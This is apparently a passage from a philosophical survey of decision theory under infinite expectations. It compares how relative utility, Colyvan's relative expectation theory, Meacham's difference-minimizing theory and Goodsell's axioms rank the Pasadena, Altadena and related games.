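For example, the same method can measure Altadena against a game that pays two units more than Pasadena in every state. Pasadena is the base-point, and all three games use the same coin.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena (base-point) | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 |
| Pasadena plus 2 | 4 | 0 | 14/3 | −2 | 42/5 |

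The agent chooses between a ticket for Altadena and a mixture that gives a ticket for Pasadena plus 2 with probability α and a ticket for Pasadena otherwise. A spinner independent of the coin determines which ticket the mixture gives.

If the first heads comes on toss 1, Altadena pays 3. The mixture pays 4 with probability α and 2 otherwise, so its expectation in that state is 2 + 2α. The two are equally good when α is 1/2. If the first heads comes on toss 4, Altadena pays −3 and the mixture has an expectation of −4 + 2α, so α is again 1/2. The same is true in every state, because Altadena always adds one unit to the Pasadena payoff and the mixture adds 2α units on average. The result is

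U(Altadena, Pasadena plus 2; Pasadena) = 1/2.

The calculation with the spinner does not require a value for Pasadena. Someone who did assign values, with v for Pasadena, v + 1 for Altadena and v + 2 for Pasadena plus 2, would get the same result from the original formula: (v + 1 − v)/(v + 2 − v) = 1/2. Because v cancels, the ratio is the same whether v is ln 2, 50 or −1,000.

It does need the assumption that if two options are equally good given each state, they are equally good overall, and if one is better given each state, it is better overall. The better-prizes axiom supports this principle for a finite number of states, since an agent can replace the prizes one at a time. With infinitely many states, she would never finish replacing them, so the principle has to be a separate assumption.

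Statewise dominance is too weak to replace it. An agent who valued Pasadena, Altadena and Pasadena plus 2 at 12, 13 and 20 would rank the three games as dominance requires, but her relative utility for Altadena would be (13 − 12)/(20 − 12) = 1/8. She would exchange Altadena for a mixture with a 20% chance of Pasadena plus 2 and an 80% chance of Pasadena, which she values at 13.6. In every state, she would be giving up one sure unit for a 20% chance of two. Dominance doesn't forbid this, because the mixture sometimes pays more than Altadena.

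On the other hand, the assumption leads to contradictions if it applies to all gambles. Suppose one envelope contains 2ⁿ units of utility and another contains 2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹. A fair coin decides which envelope is on the left. If the left envelope contains 1 unit, the right one must contain 2. If the left one contains a larger amount x, the right one contains x/2 with probability 3/5 and 2x with probability 2/5, for an expectation of 1.1x. The right envelope is therefore better whatever the left one contains, so the assumption implies that it is better overall. But the same argument starting from the right envelope implies that the left one is better.

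An agent can avoid this contradiction by accepting the assumption only for options whose payoffs differ by no more than some fixed amount. The expected difference between two such options always exists and doesn't depend on how she divides up the states. This restricted assumption doesn't cover the two envelopes, whose contents can differ by any amount, but it is enough for the Altadena calculation, because Altadena always pays exactly one unit more or less than the mixture.

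The comparison also relies on the games sharing a coin, because with separate coins their payoffs would no longer differ by a fixed amount. The agent could still reach a ratio of 1/2 with separate coins if she also accepted a strong enough form of what Meacham calls Stochastic Equivalence. Under this principle, two options with the same probabilities of the same utilities are either both permissible or both impermissible. The stronger form would make her indifferent between such options, so she could replace each game with a version that uses a common coin. Meacham finds the principle obvious, but notes that several authors reject it.

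## Ranking the Pasadena game against other options

Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008) compares two options without a third one as zero point. In each state, the agent subtracts one option's payoff from the other's and multiplies the difference by the probability of the state. She then adds up the results:

RE(A, B) = Σ p(s) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)].

This total is the relative expectation of A over B. If it is positive, she should choose A. If it is negative, she should choose B, and if it is zero, she may choose either. As with ordinary expectations, the total must be the same whatever order the terms are added in. Otherwise the theory does not rank A and B.

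If both options have finite expectations, subtracting one option's payoffs from the other's before taking the expectation doesn't change the ranking. If they don't, the subtraction can cancel the terms that prevent a finite expectation. For example, consider a version of Altadena that pays one unit more than Pasadena unless the first heads comes on toss 100, in which case it pays one unit less. Dominance cannot rank the two games because each pays more than the other in some outcome. The relative expectation of this version over Pasadena is 1 − 2/2¹⁰⁰, so it is better by almost one unit.

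*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) places Colyvan's theory among those that order gambles without giving them numerical values.

### Verdicts on four choices

| Choice | Relative expectation | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| Altadena or Pasadena, same coin | Altadena, by 1 unit | Altadena |
| Altadena or Pasadena, separate coins | No verdict | Altadena, if only the probabilities of payoffs matter |
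| Pasadena or nothing | No verdict | No verdict |
| Big bet or small bet, where the choice affects the coin | No verdict | Big bet |

If both games use the same coin tosses, Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena in every state, so its relative expectation over Pasadena is 1 under Colyvan's rule. Relative utility also favors Altadena, which scores 1/2 on the scale from Pasadena to Pasadena plus 2. But that result requires a separate assumption about comparing options state by state, whereas Colyvan's rule already includes that comparison.

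With separate coins, each state is a pair of results, one for each coin. In the states where Pasadena's coin lands heads on the first toss, Pasadena pays 2, so the differences are Altadena's payoffs minus 2. The positive and negative parts of these differences both have infinite weighted sums, so the whole calculation has no total. Altadena's relative utility is still 1/2 if only probabilities matter to the agent, since she can then treat the games as if they used one coin.

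If the alternative is receiving nothing, the payoff differences are the Pasadena game's own payoffs, and the original problem returns. Relative utility theory gives no verdict either, because Fine showed that the standard axioms allow an agent to rank the game anywhere. On Colyvan's rule, as Meacham states it, an option is permissible if its relative expectation is at least 0 against every alternative, and impermissible if it is negative against some alternative. An undefined relative expectation meets neither condition, so the lack of a verdict does not make both options permissible.

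Vallentyne and Lauwers fill this gap by using the weak expectation of the difference. Their version ranks Pasadena ln 2 above getting nothing. It also ranks Altadena one unit above Pasadena when the two games use separate coins, because the average difference over many plays is almost certain to be near (1 + ln 2) − ln 2. It does not help when one Arroyo game pays an extra unit but uses a different dart from the other, because the difference between them has no weak expectation.

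### When the choice affects the probabilities

The last row of the table is an example from Meacham. An agent can take a big bet, which wins 2 on tails and loses 2 on heads, or a small bet, which wins or loses 1. Her friend Smith will toss the coin. If she takes the big bet, Smith will find out and use a biased coin that lands tails two times in three. If she takes the small bet, Smith will use a fair coin.

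The big bet has an expectation of 2/3 and the small bet has an expectation of 0, so the choice is easy. But relative expectation theory requires one probability for each state, and here the probability of tails depends on the bet. The fair coin's probabilities would give a difference of 0 and the biased coin's would give 1/3, but the correct difference is 2/3.

Bartha criticizes Colyvan's theory for this restriction. Relative utilities avoid it because they treat each bet as a gamble with its own probabilities. On a scale where a sure loss of 2 scores 0 and a sure gain of 2 scores 1, the big bet scores 2/3 and the small bet scores ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½.

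A defender of Colyvan could adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause. As Meacham notes, the problem then doesn't arise. The four states can describe how each of Smith's coins would land if he tossed it, and the agent's choice doesn't affect these states. The big bet does better by 1 or 3 units with probability 1/3 each, and worse by 3 or 1 units with probability 1/6 each, so its expected advantage is 2/3 of a unit.

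This defence works for ordinary bets, but it uses a separate coin for each option. If Smith used one coin for the Altadena game and another for the Pasadena game, the relative expectation would again not exist.

The same restriction matters in a case from Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, which Bartha discusses. An agent chooses between pizza and Chinese food, and each order carries some chance of a Pasadena game. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 for both, but different events would trigger the game. Relative expectation theory does not rank the two orders. On Bartha's axioms, each order is a gamble between the game and a meal, with the same probabilities, so the agent should order the better meal.

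If the chances differ, she also has to know how the game compares with ordinary payoffs. Suppose pizza is worth 10 and ordering it carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of playing the game instead of eating, while Chinese food is worth 9 and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance. Ordering pizza is better only if playing the Pasadena game is better than a sure loss of 989, and neither theory determines whether it is.

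Relative utilities do better in another case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Martin Peterson. The Leningrad game pays the same as St Petersburg, plus a free St Petersburg game if the first heads comes on toss 3. The Leningradskij game gives the free game on toss 2, which is twice as likely. Relative expectation theory can't rank the two, because the comparison adds a positive infinity to a negative one. If the agent measures both games against St Petersburg, with a sure 0 as base-point, Leningrad scores 1 + 1/8 and Leningradskij scores 1 + 1/4. *Evaluating the Infinite* likewise values a chance p of playing St Petersburg at p times the value of the full game. It uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. Vallentyne and Lauwers instead regard the Leningrad games as incomparable.

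### Colyvan and Hájek's reply

Colyvan and Hájek reply to Bartha that both theories make progress on the problems, but neither solves all of them. Neither theory settles the choice between the Pasadena game and nothing, which supports their conclusion.

They also propose a way to apply relative expectation theory to options that depend on different events. In their example, one bet pays $5 if a coin lands heads and another pays $6 if a die lands on an even number. They match states with equal probability, so heads goes with even and tails with odd. The die bet pays $1 more in the first pair and the same in the second, so its relative expectation over the coin bet is 50 cents. If Altadena and Pasadena were played on separate coins, one could match a first heads on toss n of one coin with a first heads on toss n of the other. Altadena's payoff would then be higher by 1 in every pair.

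Meacham objects that the agent doesn't have to describe the states this way. She could instead use the four combinations of coin and die results as her states. For the two bets, this again gives 50 cents. For Altadena and Pasadena, using combinations of outcomes gives no total, while the matching gives 1, so the verdict depends on how she describes the situation.

Matching also fails if the coins differ slightly. Meacham points out that a tiny difference in the probabilities leaves no equal states to match, yet should not appreciably affect the choice. This is convincing if only a few probabilities change. Altadena is still obviously better if its first heads comes on toss 1 with probability 0.4999 instead of 0.5 and on toss 2 with probability 0.2501 instead of 0.25, and all its other probabilities stay the same.

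A constant bias is different because its effect on extreme payoffs builds up with every toss. If Pasadena's coin lands heads with probability 0.5001, the largest payoffs become so much rarer that the game has an ordinary expectation of about 0.693. If the probability is 0.4999, the probability-weighted payoffs eventually grow without limit, and the game doesn't even have a weak expectation.

### Meacham's repair

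Meacham proposes to stop matching payoffs by state. The agent lines up each option's payoffs from worst to best, giving each one a width equal to its probability, and subtracts one line from the other. For the big and small bets, this gives:

| Part of the line | Big bet | Small bet | Width × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst third | −2 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Next sixth | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Best half | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

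The total is 2/3, as it should be. The method also works for games with no worst or best payoff, since each payoff still has a definite place in the order. Altadena's line is one unit above Pasadena's everywhere, so Altadena is better by 1 whichever coins the games use. In the example with two altered probabilities, Altadena is better by 0.9996.

Comparing the Pasadena game with getting nothing still gives no total, because lining up the payoffs doesn't remove the infinite gains and losses. Meacham's full proposal, Difference Minimizing Theory, therefore adds Easwaran's principal values, which make the Pasadena game worth ln 2 more than getting nothing. Without principal values, the method also gives no ranking when one of the coins has a constant bias.

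The lines depend only on the probabilities of the payoffs, so two options with the same probabilities always rank equally. Vallentyne and Lauwers reject this result for some games. Suppose a second coin determines which of two players receives a St Petersburg prize while the other gets nothing. Each player faces the same probabilities, but the difference between their payoffs has infinite expected gains and losses. Vallentyne and Lauwers consider the two positions incomparable.

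Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2009) have a more serious argument against treating such options as equal. As Meacham reports, they derive a contradiction from this principle and some plausible assumptions. A simple puzzle of this kind uses a St Petersburg game and an extra coin. Game X doubles the St Petersburg payoff if the extra coin lands heads and pays 2 if it lands tails. Game Y swaps heads and tails. Both give a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on, just like St Petersburg. An agent who cares only about probabilities should therefore be indifferent between St Petersburg and a random choice between X and Y. But however the coins land, the average of X and Y is one unit more than the St Petersburg payoff.

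One can avoid this problem by denying that an option must be better overall if it is better on average in every state. The two-envelope case gives an independent reason to deny this when the differences between payoffs have no limit. Restricting the assumption therefore seems better than holding that the choice of coin can make two games with identical probabilities incomparable.

### Goodsell's symmetry axioms

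Goodsell derives relative expectation theory from more general axioms. He treats a gamble as nothing more than a list of probabilities for outcomes, so it makes no difference which coin a game uses. He assumes stochastic dominance and ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expectations. His other main axioms are:

- Totality: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
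- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking.
- Symmetry: shifting or stretching all payoffs preserves the ranking, and reversing them reverses it.
- Continuity: if a series of gambles gets ever closer to a final one, in the sense that the expected size of the difference in payoffs shrinks to zero, and each is at least as good as some other gamble, then so is the final one.

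The axioms other than continuity imply Colyvan's rule when the difference between two options' payoffs takes only finitely many values. Adding continuity extends the rule to all differences that have an expectation.

These axioms also give both the Arroyo and Pasadena games a value of ln 2. The proof for the Arroyo game begins by adding half a unit to every payoff:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
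| Probability | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 |
| Arroyo | 2 | −3 | 4 | −5 |
| Arroyo plus ½ | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

Each loss now has a gain of the same size, and the gain is more likely. The gain of 2.5 has an extra probability of 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and the gain of 4.5 has an extra 1/12 − 1/20 = 1/30. If the game paid 0 in these extra cases, its gains and losses would balance exactly.

By totality, the balanced game must be worth 0, because it can be neither better nor worse than a sure 0. If it were better, reversing all its payoffs would make it worse than 0. But reversing the payoffs gives the same game, so it would be both better and worse than 0. The same contradiction follows if it were worse.

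Arroyo plus ½ differs from the balanced game only by the extra gains. Their expectation is 2.5 × 1/3 + 4.5 × 1/30 + …, which adds up to ½ + ln 2. None of these terms is negative, so the order in which they are added doesn't affect the sum. By relative expectation theory, Arroyo plus ½ is worth ½ + ln 2, and subtracting the half unit leaves ln 2 for Arroyo.

Goodsell compares the Pasadena game with a game that has larger losses. The comparison game pays 2, −4, 8/3, −16/3 and so on, so each loss is twice the gain before it and half as likely. Its relative expectation against Pasadena is −ln 2. He then uses totality and symmetry to show that the comparison game is worth 0, which makes Pasadena worth ln 2. Hájek had already counted six proposals that support this value, including weak expectations. The axioms also imply that the Alternating St Petersburg game, which pays −2, 4, −8 and so on,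 is worth −½, although that game has neither a weak expectation nor a principal value.

Totality closes the value gap Bartha leaves open. Without it, the argument about the balanced game shows only that the game is neither better nor worse than 0, and the two could still be incomparable. For example, a ranking that lines up payoffs from worst to best, without principal values, satisfies all of Goodsell's other axioms but does not rank the Pasadena game against 0.

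Totality is not enough by itself, since an agent who values Pasadena at 50 can also have a complete ranking. The symmetry axioms rule out 50. They are hard to reject for someone who cares only about probabilities and the relative sizes of payoffs. Totality is more doubtful, because an agent may understand everything about two games and still have no reason to rank one above the other or to call them equal. Goodsell also notes a result by Luc Lauwers that makes totality, given the other assumptions, unacceptable to constructivists, who hold that a mathematical object exists only if one can construct it. Goodsell's own consistency proof shows that some complete ranking extends an incomplete one, but not how to construct it.
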